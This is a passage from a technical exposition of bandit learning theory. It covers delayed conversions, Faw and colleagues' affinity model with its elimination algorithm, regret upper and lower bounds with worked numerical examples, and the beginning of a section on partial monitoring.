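Delays permanently slow learning if the system stops tracking each display after m rounds, because the weights then never exceed τ_m. DelayedUCB needs about log(n)/(2τ_m²Δ²) displays to rule out an inferior advert with gap Δ, so it needs four times as many if half of all conversions come too late. The regret bound has a factor of only 1/τ_m because Vernade and colleagues count only the conversions that arrive in time. If late sales also matter to the advertiser, the factor is 1/τ_m². A second algorithm, DelayedKLUCB, exploits the lower noise of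 rare outcomes. At conversion rates of one or two per cent, it needs only about twice as many displays when half of the conversions are lost.

The learner could avoid partial weights by ignoring every display from the last m rounds. This works just as well in the long run but delays learning at the start. Vernade and colleagues simulated three adverts with conversion rates of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.03, an average delay of 500 rounds and a cut-off of m = 1,000 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring recent displays caused a phase of linear regret that the corrected estimates largely avoided.

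These results rely on delays that have the same known distribution for every advert and do not depend on whether the outcome is good. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) allows the delay to depend on the reward and to be infinite, so that some reports never arrive. The learner can still do well without any reports from the best arm if, for some c below 1, all but a fraction cΔ_i of the reports from each inferior arm i arrive within a limited time. At c = 1, the worst-case regret is linear.

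## Unknown weights: sampling all remaining arms equally

A learner that does not know the weights can still compare the arms' raw feedback if it chooses the arms in rotation, which keeps the weights nearly equal. Faw and colleagues use this idea in an elimination algorithm and prove that its regret grows logarithmically if the horizon is long enough. The algorithm is essentially one that Peter Auer and Ronald Ortner published in 2010 for unbiased feedback. The learner has to know the number of arms and the horizon, but not the bias function f, the initial counts or the gaps.

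### The algorithm

The learner first chooses every arm once and ignores the feedback, so that no arm has a count of zero. It then works in phases, numbered r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and starts with all K arms active. In phase r it does the following:

1. Choose the active arms in a fixed rotation until each has had m_r turns.
2. Average each active arm's feedback from this phase only.
3. Drop every arm whose average is more than 2^(−r) below the highest average.

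A dropped arm never returns. Once a single arm is left, the learner chooses it for the rest of the horizon. The number of turns per arm is

m_r = 2^(2r+5) log(12K²r²n/π²).

The tolerance 2^(−r) halves from one phase to the next, and the number of turns roughly quadruples. The paper's appendix proves the guarantee for this schedule. The main text has 2^(2r+6), which doubles the number of turns, and misprints π² as r².

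Ignoring the earlier phases wastes only about a quarter of the observations, because each phase is much longer than the one before. It also discards the feedback collected when the initial counts distorted the shares most.

### Why the best arm survives

Let W̄_i be the average weight of arm i over its turns in a phase, and W̄_* the average weight of the best arm. The best arm's average feedback exceeds that of arm i by an expected

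μ*W̄_* − μ_iW̄_i = Δ_iW̄_* + μ_i(W̄_* − W̄_i).

The first term on the right is the true gap times a weight, so it is never negative. The second term comes from unequal weights and can have either sign. If it is large and negative, the learner drops the best arm and never detects the mistake. On their poster, Faw and colleagues call this the main challenge of the proof.

Comparing any two active arms gives a bound on the second term. Both have had the same number of turns since the start, so their counts differ by at most D, the difference between the largest and smallest initial counts. Their turns also come at different times in a rotation, and with a active arms, the total count rises by up to a − 1 between the two turns. Their shares therefore differ by at most (a + D)/N, where N is the total count at the start of that rotation, including initial counts. By the Lipschitz condition, their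 weights differ by at most L(a + D)/N.

Each rotation raises N by a, so the sum of these differences over a phase grows only logarithmically. Dividing by the number of turns gives

|W̄_i − W̄_j| ≤ (L/m_r) × [1 + (1 + D/a) log(1 + a m_r/N_r)],

where N_r is the total count at the start of phase r. Because m_r grows as 4^r, this bound shrinks roughly as 4^(−r), while the tolerance shrinks only as 2^(−r). If the second term is small enough in the first few phases, it stays small enough.

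The proof splits the tolerance into two halves of 2^(−r−1), one for unequal weights and one for noise. As long as neither exceeds its half, the best arm cannot fall more than 2^(−r) behind. For any pair of arms, the noise exceeds its half with probability at most

exp(−m_r/(16 × 4^r)) = (12K²r²n/π²)^(−2).

The probability of a mistake, summed over all pairs and phases, is less than 1/n. So even if a mistake means playing a suboptimal arm i for the whole horizon, it adds at most Δ_i per arm to the expected regret.

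An inferior arm is eliminated by the time its gap times the weight exceeds 2 × 2^(−r). The observed difference is then above 2^(−r), even if unequal weights and noise each contribute their full half of 2^(−r) in the inferior arm's favour. The weight cannot collapse before then because f is non-decreasing.

### The regret bounds

Adding up the turns until an arm's removal gives the explicit bound

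R(n) ≤ Σ [Δ_i + (2^11/3) log(12K²n³/π²)/(Δ_i w_i²)],

where the sum runs over the arms with a positive gap. Here w_i is a lower limit on arm i's average weight in the last phase but one before the learner should have dropped it. The bound requires true means between 0 and 1, weights between 0 and 1, and a horizon long enough for the difference in initial counts.

If no initial count exceeds 128 log(12K²n/π²), which is the number of turns in phase 1, then w_i can be replaced by f(1/(15K)). The regret is then at most of order

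f(1/(15K))^(−2) × Σ log(n)/Δ_i.

The sum is the same as for unbiased feedback, so the bias only multiplies it by a factor that depends on f and K. This factor is 225K² for f(x) = x, 50,625K⁴ for f(x) = x², and at most 4 for the sigmoid. Faw and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that much of the dependence on K is unavoidable.

The constant 15 comes from a loose estimate. After phase 1, an active arm has had x ≥ m_1 turns, and no arm has had more than x + 1. Its share is therefore at least x/(t_0 + Kx + K − 1), where t_0 is the sum of the initial counts. If no initial count exceeds m_1, this is at least about 1/(2K). Replacing 15 with 2 reduces the factor for f(x) = x from 225K² to about 4K².

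A second bound does not depend on the gaps. Arms with a gap below some value δ lose at most nδ between them, however often the learner chooses them, and the first bound covers the others. Choosing δ to balance the two parts gives regret of order

f(1/(15K))^(−1) × √(Kn log(n)).

The weight appears only once in this bound and is not squared. The appendix version instead evaluates f at the smallest initial count divided by t_0 + K − 1, which requires no limit on the largest count.

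### An example with ten arms

In an example with K = 10, f(x) = x, a horizon of one billion rounds and all initial counts equal to 1, one arm is better than the other nine by 0.2. Sampling the arms in rotation keeps each arm's share at about 0.1, so the best arm's mean feedback is only about 0.02 higher than that of the others.

| Phase | Tolerance | Turns per arm | Rounds so far, all arms |
|---|---|---|---|
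| 1 | 0.5 | 3,267 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 13,778 | 170,000 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 56,773 | 738,000 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 231,805 | 3.1 million |
| 5 | 0.0313 | 941,844 | 12.5 million |
| 6 | 0.0156 | 3,815,165 | 50.6 million |

A difference of 0.02 is within the tolerance of phase 5 but exceeds that of phase 6. With noise of standard deviation 1, the difference between two averages in phase 6 has a standard deviation of about 0.0007, so the learner almost certainly drops all nine inferior arms at the end of that phase. The proof guarantees this only by the end of phase 7, because it requires the difference to be twice the tolerance. The weights hardly matter here because they are nearly equal. In phase 1 they contribute less than 0.003 to the difference, and the proof allows 0.25.

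By then each arm has been sampled about 5.1 million times, and the regret is 9 × 0.2 × 5.1 million, or about 9.1 million. With unbiased feedback, the observed difference would be 0.2, the same algorithm would drop the nine arms in phase 3, and the regret would be about 133,000. A tenfold smaller difference should require 100 times as many observations. Here it requires only 69 times as many, because the tolerance changes in steps. The difference of 0.2 is well above the tolerance in phase 3, while 0.02 is only slightly above the tolerance in phase 6.

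Even the unbiased figure is about 70 times the Lai–Robbins benchmark of 1,865, so the schedule is very cautious. With the same arms and a horizon below about 45 million rounds, the learner would not finish phase 6. It would sample all ten arms equally until the end and lose 0.18 per round, as would a learner that ignores the feedback.

The explicit bound is even looser. With w_i = 1/150, it is about 46 billion in this example, although no policy can lose more than 200 million. It becomes informative only at a horizon of about 3 × 10^11. The theorem establishes how regret grows with n, but a firm could not use it to predict its losses.

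### How long the horizon has to be

The guarantee applies only if the horizon is long enough for the unequal weights to stay within their half of the tolerance. The appendix gives this condition as

log(nK) ≥ (μ*L/32) × [1 + max(A, B)],

where A = (1 + D/K) log(1 + 256 log(12K²n/π²)) covers phase 1 and B = (1 + D) log(13) covers all later phases.

With ten arms, L = 1 and a best mean of 1, the condition gives the following horizons.

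| Difference in initial counts | Shortest horizon covered |
|---|---|
| 0 | any |
| 100 | 340 |
| 200 | 1 million |
| 500 | 3 × 10^16 |
| 1,000 | 7 × 10^33 |

The required horizon grows tenfold for each increase of about 29 in the difference. The learner can run the algorithm without knowing L or D, but it cannot then check whether the guarantee applies. The simplified condition in the main text and on the poster looks milder because it divides D by K. B does not include that division, and it determines every row of the table except the first.

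Most of this requirement comes from loose bounds in the proof. B is calculated as if only one arm were left in later phases, though an error is possible only when at least two are left. The proof also requires the term from unequal weights to be at most 4^(−r), when 2^(−r−1) would be enough. Substituting D = 1,000 and n = 1 million into the bound on the weights, with the smallest count equal to 1, gives at most 0.14 in phase 1, where the limit is 0.25. It gives at most 0.03 in phase 2, where the limit is 0.125, and about 0.012 in phase 3, where the limit is 0.0625. The best arm is therefore already safe at a million rounds, rather than only at 7 × 10^33.

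The algorithm can work even from a start that this sharper calculation does not cover. One example is the earlier pair of arms, with true means of 0.8 and 0.4, initial counts of 100 and 10,000 and f(x) = x, over a horizon of one million. The condition in the appendix would require a horizon of about 10^275.

| Phase | Tolerance | Turns per arm | Better arm's mean feedback | Worse arm's mean feedback |
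|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1,971 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 8,593 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 36,033 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 148,848 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The better arm looks worse in the first two phases, but the tolerance is still wide enough to keep it. By phase 3 the rotation has brought the shares close together and the ranking is right. The learner drops the worse arm at the end of phase 4, after about 391,000 rounds.

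If the worse arm starts with a count of 100,000 instead, 8,593 turns are too few to change the shares much. The feedback means in phase 2 are about 0.04 and 0.38, and the learner permanently drops the better arm.

Elimination does no better at any realistic horizon on the instance for which UCB provably has linear regret. The initial counts are 10 and about 2.06 million, so the feedback means in phase 1 are close to 0 and 0.8, and the learner drops the better arm at the first opportunity. The better arm would survive phase 1 only if log(n) were about 10,000. Meeting the condition in the appendix would require log(n) to be about 149,000, so n would have more than 64,000 digits. Elimination also fails at a million rounds on the milder variant with counts of 10 and 7,500, because the feedback means in phase 1 are about 0.09 and 0.72. It starts to work on that variant at a horizon of around 10^15.

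If the learner knows an upper limit on the initial counts, it can avoid these failures by sampling all arms equally for a while before phase 1 and ignoring the feedback. In the milder variant, 20,000 such turns per arm would bring the feedback means to 0.38 and 0.46, which is close enough for the learner to keep the better arm until the ranking is right. With a gap of 0.1, these turns add 2,000 to the regret, regardless of the horizon.

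### The simulations

Faw and colleagues tested how much the initial counts matter with Gaussian feedback and f(x) = x. They ran the algorithm ten times per setting and counted a run as a failure if it chose the worse arm in more than half of the rounds. Because the algorithm samples the remaining arms equally, this happens only if it drops the better arm. For a fixed horizon, failures appeared once the difference in initial counts was large enough. With a longer horizon, the difference had to be larger.

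The schedule explains both results. The length of a phase depends on the horizon only through the horizon's logarithm, so the difference the algorithm can tolerate grows slowly with the horizon. With two arms, going from a million rounds to a trillion lengthens phase 1 by a factor of only 1.9.

A second experiment used f(x) = x^α and raised α from 1 to 4.5. As before, the algorithm failed at a fixed horizon once α was large enough, and with a longer horizon it failed only at a larger α. A larger α makes f steeper, so the same difference in shares is more misleading. An arm half as good as another needs more than twice the other's share to look better when α = 1, but a share 17% larger is enough when α = 4.5.

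The number of times the algorithm chose the inferior arm was proportional to 1/Δ², as the theory predicts, but it rose in steps, at gaps where Δ/K equals a power of one half. These counts are averages over only three runs per setting. In the example with ten arms, one step is at a gap of 0.156, so if the gap were 0.15 instead of 0.2, the nine inferior arms would remain for a seventh phase and receive about four times as many turns.

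The last experiment varied the number of arms, K. Regret grew much faster with K for f(x) = x² than for the other functions. For the sigmoid, regret was higher than with unbiased feedback but did not depend on K. These results agree with the factors in the regret bound.

### Why the learner has to know the horizon

The number of turns in each phase contains log(n), which keeps the probability of dropping the best arm at about 1/n. If the learner plans for a thousand rounds but plays a billion, its probability of dropping the best arm is far too high for the longer horizon.

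The doubling trick is a well-known solution in standard bandit problems. The learner guesses a horizon, runs the algorithm until that horizon is reached, then doubles the guess and starts again from nothing. Each run corrects any mistake in the one before. Faw and colleagues point out that this does not work in the affinity model, since the feedback depends on the entire history. The shares carry over even if the learner deletes its own records.

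Suppose two arms have true means of 0.9 and 0.8, f(x) = x, and the first run drops the better arm by bad luck. After 100,000 rounds the counts are 10,000 and 90,000. The learner restarts with a horizon of 200,000 and gives each arm about 1,765 turns in phase 1. The feedback means are about 0.10 and 0.71, so it drops the better arm again. The counts are even more unequal by the next restart. The first run has a fixed length, so its probability of error does not shrink as the total horizon grows, and expected regret grows linearly, though with a very small slope.

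Faw and colleagues say it is unclear whether any policy has sublinear regret without knowing the horizon. A short calculation suggests that such a policy exists if the learner knows the weights. Suppose f(x) = x and the learner knows the initial counts. It chooses every arm at least t^(3/4) times in the first t rounds, and otherwise chooses the arm with the highest estimate ΣWY/ΣW². Even an arm chosen only this minimum number of times has a share of about t^(−1/4), so its effective sample size is of order t^(3/4) × t^(−1/2) = t^(1/4). This grows faster than log(t), so the estimates become reliable, and the regret is of order n^(3/4).

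If f is unknown, the learner can compare arms only at equal shares, and levelling the counts late in the game takes a constant fraction of all the rounds so far. Randomisation seems to offer a way out, at least in principle. Divide the rounds into blocks, each many times as long as everything before it. At the start of block k, the learner does one of two things:

- With probability 1/k, it chooses the lagging arms until all counts are level, samples every arm equally and ranks them afresh.
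- Otherwise, it continues with the arm it currently considers best.

An early mistake survives until block k with probability of order 1/k, and the probability of a new ranking in that block is of the same order. Since k grows as log(n), the expected regret is of order n/log(n), provided that f is positive at a share of 1/K. This is sublinear, but regret per round would fall too slowly to be of much practical use, because log(n) is only about 21 for a billion rounds.

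Faw and colleagues' algorithm requires a known horizon, and no published work appears to have removed that requirement. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, cites their paper and models teams that hire their own replacements, but proves no regret bounds. In that model, a chance majority of seven to five can last a long time if members prefer their own type, and a weaker preference is enough to sustain it when there are more applicants. Giving both groups equal seats on the hiring panel removes the majority's advantage.

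The same step would simplify the affinity model. If a firm could give each group a fixed share 1/K of the panel, regardless of whom it hired, every weight would stay at f(1/K). The feedback would then match an ordinary bandit's with all gaps multiplied by f(1/K), and UCB would have logarithmic regret for any initial counts, without needing the horizon as an input.

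## How much regret the changing weights force

When an arm's weight equals its share, the regret of the elimination algorithm is of order K² times what it would be with unbiased feedback. Faw and colleagues prove that no sensible policy can avoid most of this factor, even one that knows the bias function f, the initial counts and the horizon. The extra regret arises because an arm with a small share gives a weak signal and the learner cannot give many arms a large share at once, not because the learner doesn't know the bias.

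### The theorem and its conditions

Like the Lai–Robbins benchmark, the theorem applies only to policies that do reasonably well on every problem. Fix f and the initial counts, and consider all problems with Gaussian feedback of variance 1 and gaps of at most 1. A policy is consistent if there are constants C and a, with a between 0 and 1, such that

R(n) ≤ C n^a for every horizon n and every problem in this class.

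C may depend on K, f and the initial counts, but not on the true means. The learner may use a different policy for each horizon, which matters because elimination requires n as an input. Elimination satisfies the definition for any a above ½ wherever its gap-independent guarantee applies. No policy can satisfy it for any a below ½, since worst-case regret is of order √n even with unbiased feedback.

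For large n, the regret of any consistent policy is then at least of order

f(β′/K)^(−2) × Σ log(n)/Δ_i, where β′ is of order log(K).

The sum is the same as for unbiased feedback. For f(x) = x the factor in front of it is K²/log²(K), and for f(x) = x² it is K⁴/log⁴(K). This form of the theorem has four conditions:

- The weights lie between 0 and 1.
- There is a single best arm, and its true mean is below 1. The proof needs room to raise another arm's mean above it.
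- The largest gap is at most a constant times the smallest positive gap.
- f(4/K) is no smaller than some fixed power of 1/K. Powers of the share and the sigmoid satisfy this, but f(x) = exp(−1/x) does not, because its weight at a share of 4/K is exp(−K/4).

A more general version in the appendix requires only that a fixed fraction of the arms have comparable gaps. Faw and colleagues state on their poster that these gaps may differ by a factor as large as a power of K. The larger bound then covers only some of these arms, at least a quarter, and the policy determines which. Every other inferior arm contributes the usual log(n)/Δ_i.

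### What a pull reveals at a small weight

The proof begins like the Lai–Robbins argument, with an altered problem in which the true mean of an inferior arm i is higher by (1 + ε)Δ_i, for a small positive ε, so that arm i is the best. Everything else stays the same, including f and the initial counts. A consistent policy has to collect enough evidence to tell the two problems apart.

If the learner chooses arm i at weight W, its feedback means in the two problems differ by W(1 + ε)Δ_i, so the pull adds half the square of this difference to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pulls of other arms still add nothing, because their weights depend only on past choices. Adding up the evidence over the rounds gives the divergence between the two records of choices and feedback:

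D = ½(1 + ε)²Δ_i² × E[Σ W_i(t)²],

where the sum runs over the pulls of arm i. This sum is the arm's effective sample size. With unbiased feedback every weight is 1, so the sum is simply the number of pulls.

In an example with ten arms and f(x) = x, the best arm has a true mean of 0.7 and another arm has a true mean of 0.5, which the altered problem raises to 0.71. One pull of that other arm adds 0.21²/2, or about 0.022, to the divergence at a share of 1, but only 0.00022 at a share of 0.1. For a horizon of a billion rounds, log(n) is about 20.7, so reaching a divergence of log(n) takes about 940 pulls at a share of 1 and 94,000 at a share of 0.1.

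Since no weight exceeds 1, the formula shows that the affinity model is at least as hard as the standard bandit problem. Proving that it is harder requires a tighter upper limit on the weights. No useful limit holds for a single arm, because the learner can keep choosing that arm until its share is close to 1 and then learn about it as fast as in the standard problem. The rest of the proof shows that the learner cannot do this for many arms without incurring high regret.

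### Stopping when an arm's share becomes large

Faw and colleagues define τ_i as the first round, once n_0 rounds have passed, in which arm i's share exceeds β′/K, or the final round if it never does. Whether to stop in a given round depends only on what has happened so far, so the divergence formula also holds for the record up to τ_i.

The initial period n_0 is a small multiple of log(n)/Δ_max², where Δ_max is the largest gap. It is so short that even if the learner spent all of it on arm i at full weight, it would collect at most half of the effective sample size that the proof requires. After that, and until τ_i, the arm's weight is at most f(β′/K). The effective sample size at τ_i is therefore at most

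n_0 + f(β′/K)² × (pulls of arm i between n_0 and τ_i).

Stopping early also reduces the evidence that a consistent policy must have by then. To find out by how much, Faw and colleagues extend a method from *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016). Take any quantity between 0 and 1 that the record determines, and let p and q be its expected values in the original and altered problems. The divergence between the records is then at least the divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes with probabilities p and q, which is at least

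p log(1/q) − log(2).

Here the quantity is the number of rounds up to τ_i in which the learner chose some arm other than i, divided by n. In the original problem its expected value is close to E[τ_i]/n, because a consistent policy rarely chooses arm i. In the altered problem every other arm is inferior, so the expected value is at most of order n^(a−1). Substituting these values shows that D must be at least about

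(1 − a) log(n) × E[τ_i]/n.

If τ_i is on average at least a fixed fraction of the horizon, the policy needs evidence of order log(n) and must collect at least half of that evidence at weights no higher than f(β′/K). It must then choose arm i at least of order f(β′/K)^(−2) log(n)/Δ_i² times, as the theorem requires. The proof must still show that τ_i is large for many arms, or that the policy has chosen them this often anyway.

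### Five arms whose shares add up to one

In every round and under every policy, fewer than K/β arms can have a share above β/K, because the shares add up to 1. With five arms, for instance, at most two can have a share above one third, so at least three have a share of one third or less.

But the set of arms with small shares can change. A learner could choose one neglected arm until its share is large, collect strong feedback from it, and then do the same with the next. For example, if five arms have counts of 20 each, the learner could raise each arm's share to one half in turn.

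| Arm raised | Choices needed | Shares of arms 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.50, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13 |
| 2 | 120 | 0.29, 0.50, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 |
| 3 | 240 | 0.15, 0.27, 0.50, 0.04, 0.04 |
| 4 | 480 | 0.08, 0.14, 0.26, 0.50, 0.02 |
| 5 | 960 | 0.04, 0.07, 0.13, 0.26, 0.50 |

Each arm takes twice as many choices as the one before, because the earlier choices have lengthened the history and reduced the remaining arms' shares of it. For a general threshold s, each arm takes 1/(1 − s) times as many choices as the last, even if the learner wastes none. With s = β′/K, this factor is at least exp(β′/K). It is close to 1 when K is large, but it compounds, so by the time K/6 arms have passed the threshold, the number of choices each arm takes has grown by a factor of at least exp(β′/6).

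Faw and colleagues prove this growth for any order of choices. Suppose that an arm has a share of at most β/K after n_0 rounds, and that it is the j-th such arm to pass the threshold. Then the learner must have chosen it more than

((β′ − β)(t_0 + n_0)/K) × exp(β′j/K)

times since round n_0, where t_0 is the sum of the initial counts. The factor n_0 explains the initial period. It is proportional to log(n), so the cost of raising an arm's share is too. If the proof followed the arms from round 1, the history would be short and a few choices could give any arm a large share.

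The formula also explains the log(K) in the theorem. The proof sets β′ high enough for the exponential to exceed f(β/K)^(−2), with β close to 2. If the weight f(β/K) is a power of 1/K, a β′ of order log(K) is enough. If the weight were exponentially small in K, β′ would have to be of order K, and the threshold β′/K could exceed 1. The condition on f(4/K) excludes this case.

Now take β close to 2. After n_0 rounds, at least half of the inferior arms have a share of at most β/K. The first K/6 of these to pass the threshold may do so cheaply, so the proof leaves them out. About a third of all the arms remain, and for each of them one of two things is true:

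- Its share stays at or below β′/K until the horizon ends, so the learner sees only weak feedback from it after round n_0.
- Its share passes β′/K at some point, but only after the learner has chosen it at least as often as the theorem requires.

An earlier version of the work by Faw and colleagues calls such a set of arms a "bottleneck".

### From a random set of arms to a fixed one

The arms in the bottleneck can differ from run to run because they depend on the feedback and the policy's randomness. But the divergence formula uses the expected number of pulls of a fixed arm, so the proof has to find fixed arms that are in the bottleneck with reasonable probability.

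In every run, about K/3 arms are in the bottleneck, so the K arms' probabilities of being in it add up to about K/3. Let x be the number of arms whose probability is at least 1/12. The sum is then at most x + (K − x)/12, so x must be at least 3K/11, which is more than a quarter of the arms.

For each of these arms, one of the two cases has a probability of at least 1/24. If that is the case where the share stays small, then τ_i = n with that probability, so E[τ_i] is at least n/24 and the divergence argument gives the required number of pulls. If it is the case where the share passes the threshold, the expected number of pulls is at least 1/24 of an amount that is already large enough. Multiplying each arm's expected pulls by its gap and summing gives the regret bound. When the gaps are comparable, covering a quarter of the arms instead of all of them changes only the constant.

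### Comparison with the elimination algorithm

The elimination algorithm's regret bound contains the factor f(1/(15K))^(−2), whereas the lower bound contains f(β′/K)^(−2). The two bounds evaluate f at shares that differ by a factor of order log(K), so the gap between them depends on how steep f is. Faw and colleagues assume that multiplying a share by any u > 1 multiplies its weight by at most u^p, for a fixed power p. The bounds then differ by at most a factor of order log(K)^(2p).

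For f(x) = x^α, p equals α, so the difference is of order log(K)^(2α). For the sigmoid, every weight is between 0.5 and 0.73, so the bounds agree up to a constant. For these functions, the regret of elimination therefore grows with n, K and the gaps at a close to optimal rate, even though the algorithm does not take f as an input.

The theorem establishes how regret grows with K, but its constants are too large for it to show much when there are few arms. For f(x) = x and equal gaps, β′ in the proof is about 18 log(K) + 11, so the threshold share β′/K is below 1 only if there are at least 94 arms. With fewer, as when a firm chooses among ten groups, the proof gives nothing beyond the unbiased rate. Even with the most favourable exponent, a = ½, the proof guarantees more pulls of an arm than the Lai–Robbins figure of 2 log(n)/Δ² only if there are at least about 1,400 arms.

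### Removing the logarithm when f is a power

For f(x) = x, a calculation that is not in the paper gives a factor of order K², without the logarithm and with a much better constant. It uses the same facts about shares but follows all the arms at once. Let S be an arm's effective sample size, c its count and N the total count. The calculation ignores the initial counts because they are negligible over long horizons.

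When the arm's count was k, its weight was at least k/N, because the total count was no larger then than it is now. Adding up the squares for all k up to c shows that S is at least about c³/(3N²). One more pull adds (c/N)² to S, which raises the cube root of S by about

(c/N)²/(3S^(2/3)) ≤ 1/(3N²)^(1/3).

This limit is the same whichever arm the learner chooses. Summing it over all rounds shows that the cube roots of the K effective sample sizes add up to at most about (9N)^(1/3). If every arm needs an effective sample size of m, then K m^(1/3) ≤ (9N)^(1/3), and therefore

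N ≥ K³m/9.

Sampling the arms in rotation takes about K³m rounds, because each pull has weight 1/K and contributes 1/K². Any other schedule takes at least a ninth as many rounds.

The regret bound comes from applying this limit to the K − 1 inferior arms. Choosing the best arm only lowers their shares, so the limit still holds if N counts only choices of inferior arms. The bound also requires a consistent policy to learn enough about all of these arms in the same run. Comparing the original and altered problems shows that, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, the effective sample size of each inferior arm i reaches a fixed multiple of log(n)/Δ_i². If all the gaps equal Δ, regret is therefore at least of order K³ log(n)/Δ, which is K² times the unbiased rate. For policies whose regret grows more slowly than every power of n, the bound for ten arms is nine times the Lai–Robbins benchmark.

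Applying the same steps to f(x) = x^α gives a factor of order K^(2α), with a constant that depends only on α. So for these functions the logarithm is an artifact of the published proof, and elimination has the right dependence on K.

The calculation also shows that a learner could save rounds by knowing the weights. It could choose each arm in a single block just long enough to give an effective sample size of m. With ten arms and f(x) = x, this takes about 190m rounds, compared with 1,000m for rotation. The arms' shares differ from block to block, so the learner needs the weights to compare the feedback, whereas rotation works without them.

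### A function for which the bounds are far apart

The two bounds can differ enormously when f rises very steeply near a share of 1/K. One example is Faw and colleagues' bias function, which meets every condition of the lower bound. Its weight is K^(−100) for shares x up to β/K, where β can be any number between 1 and log(K), and (x − β/K + K^(−10))^10 for larger shares.

Elimination keeps the shares close to 1/K at first, where the weight is K^(−100), so its regret guarantee contains a factor of K^200. The lower bound evaluates f at a share of order log(K)/K, where the weight is roughly K^(−10), and so its factor is only about K^20, up to powers of log(K). (The paper gives the ratio of these two weights as K^10 times a power of the logarithm, but its own formula gives K^90.)

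For a learner that knows f, the lower bound is much closer to the achievable regret. If β does not grow with K, the learner can pull the arms in blocks, raising each arm's share in turn to 2β/K, where the weight is about (β/K)^10. The last block is about exp(2β) times as long as the first, a ratio that does not depend on K. The pulls near the end of each block give useful feedback, so the total regret has a factor of order K^20. A learner that does not know f could still compare arms at equal shares, but it would have to find out which share gives a usable signal. How close such a learner can come to the lower bound is an open question.

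### Fixed noise, short horizons and the worst case

The square in f(β′/K)^(−2) depends on noise that stays the same size when the signal shrinks. If the panel scales the whole reward, noise included, a learner that knows the weights can undo the scaling, so no lower bound of this kind holds. With yes-or-no feedback from a panel that overlooks some good hires, the divergence per pull is roughly proportional to W, not W², when the weight W is small. The block-length calculation then gives a factor of order K for f(x) = x, instead of K². The elimination algorithm's guarantee still has K² here because it covers noise of fixed size. Faw and colleagues do not treat yes-or-no feedback separately in their lower bound.

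Like the Lai–Robbins benchmark, the theorem also gives little information about regret over short horizons. *Explore First, Exploit Next* shows that in standard bandit problems regret grows almost linearly at first and logarithmically only in a final phase. In the affinity model the early phase lasts longer. Giving each of ten arms an effective sample size of 100 takes 1,000 rounds with unbiased feedback, but at least 11,000 with f(x) = x.

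Faw and colleagues do not prove a lower bound on the worst-case regret over all gaps. For f(x) = x, elimination's worst-case regret is at most of order K^(3/2) × √(n log(n)). The known lower bound for unbiased feedback also applies here, but it is of order √(nK), which is smaller by a factor of K√(log(n)).

The limit N ≥ K³m/9 suggests that most of this difference is real. To detect a gap of Δ, the learner needs an effective sample size of order 1/Δ² on each arm, which takes at least on the order of K³/Δ² rounds. If Δ is a small multiple of √(K³/n), the horizon is too short to detect the gap. The learner would then miss the best arm in a sizeable fraction of the n rounds and incur regret of order nΔ, or K^(3/2)√n. This argument requires n to be well above K³, so that the gap is below 1. A full proof would leave only a factor of √log(n) between the two bounds for f(x) = x, but the worst case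 for a general bias function would still be open.

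## When learning requires choosing arms known to be worse

In the affinity model, a learner can find the best arm by sampling only arms that might still be best. With other kinds of feedback, sometimes the only useful information comes from an arm the learner already knows to be worse, and the worst-case regret then grows as n^(2/3) instead of √n. The theory of partial monitoring explains when this happens.

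### A loss matrix and a feedback matrix

Aldo Rustichini introduced partial monitoring in 1999 as a general model of learning from incomplete feedback. In each round, the environment picks one of finitely many outcomes and the learner picks an arm. For each combination of arm and outcome, a loss matrix gives the loss and a feedback matrix gives the symbol the learner observes. The learner knows both matrices in advance but never sees the outcome or the loss. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single arm. When rewards are 0 or 1, the loss is 1 minus the reward.

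In a standard bandit problem the two matrices are the same, because the symbol is the loss. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) uses a spam filter as an example in which they differ. The filter can label a message as spam or genuine, with a loss of 1 if the label is wrong, but it gets no feedback on the label. It can also check the message, which incurs a loss of c and reveals whether the message is spam.

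| Arm | Loss if spam | Loss if genuine | Feedback if spam | Feedback if genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as spam | 0 | 1 | none | none |
| Mark as genuine | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| Check | c | c | "spam" | "genuine" |

The worst-case regret depends on c, the loss added by each check. It is of order n^(2/3) if c is above ½, and of order √n, up to logarithmic factors, if c is above zero but no more than ½. If c is zero, the filter checks everything and has no regret.

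### Global and local observability

To choose between two arms, a learner needs to know only the difference between their losses. Write L(a, o) for the loss of arm a under outcome o, and Φ(a, o) for the symbol. A game is globally observable if, for every pair of arms a and b, there is a function v such that

L(a, o) − L(b, o) = Σ_k v(k, Φ(k, o)) for every outcome o,

where the sum runs over all arms k. The learner can then estimate the difference by choosing arms at random. If it chooses arm k with probability p_k, the quantity v(k, symbol)/p_k has the right average.

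The spam filter is globally observable. Marking a message as spam incurs 1 less loss than marking it as genuine if the message is spam, and 1 more if it is genuine. We get this difference by setting v to −1 when a check returns "spam", +1 when it returns "genuine", and 0 for the other arms.

Local observability also requires that the learner can make the comparison using only certain arms. Each arm is optimal for some set of outcome distributions, and two arms are neighbours if their sets meet along a boundary, where both are optimal. A game is locally observable if, for every pair of neighbours, v can be zero for all arms except those that are optimal everywhere on that boundary.

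Let q be the proportion of genuine messages. Marking everything as spam has an average loss of q, marking everything as genuine has 1 − q, and checking has c. There are two cases:

- With c = 0.3, checking is best when q is between 0.3 and 0.7. Each label is a neighbour of checking, and a check reveals the difference between them. The game is locally observable.
- With c = 0.8, checking is never best. The two labels are neighbours at q = ½, and neither gives any feedback. The game is globally but not locally observable.

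A game can fail to be globally observable even when the feedback reveals most outcomes. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with six outcomes, in which arm 1 has losses of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and arm 2 has the same losses in reverse order. The learner can identify outcomes 1 to 4, but outcomes 5 and 6 produce the same symbol. Suppose outcome 1 occurs 45% of the time. The feedback is the same whether the rest are all outcome 5 or all outcome 6, but arm 1 is better by 0.6 on average in the first case, and arm 2 is better by 0.5 in the second.

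### Four rates of growth

Every finite game belongs to one of four classes.

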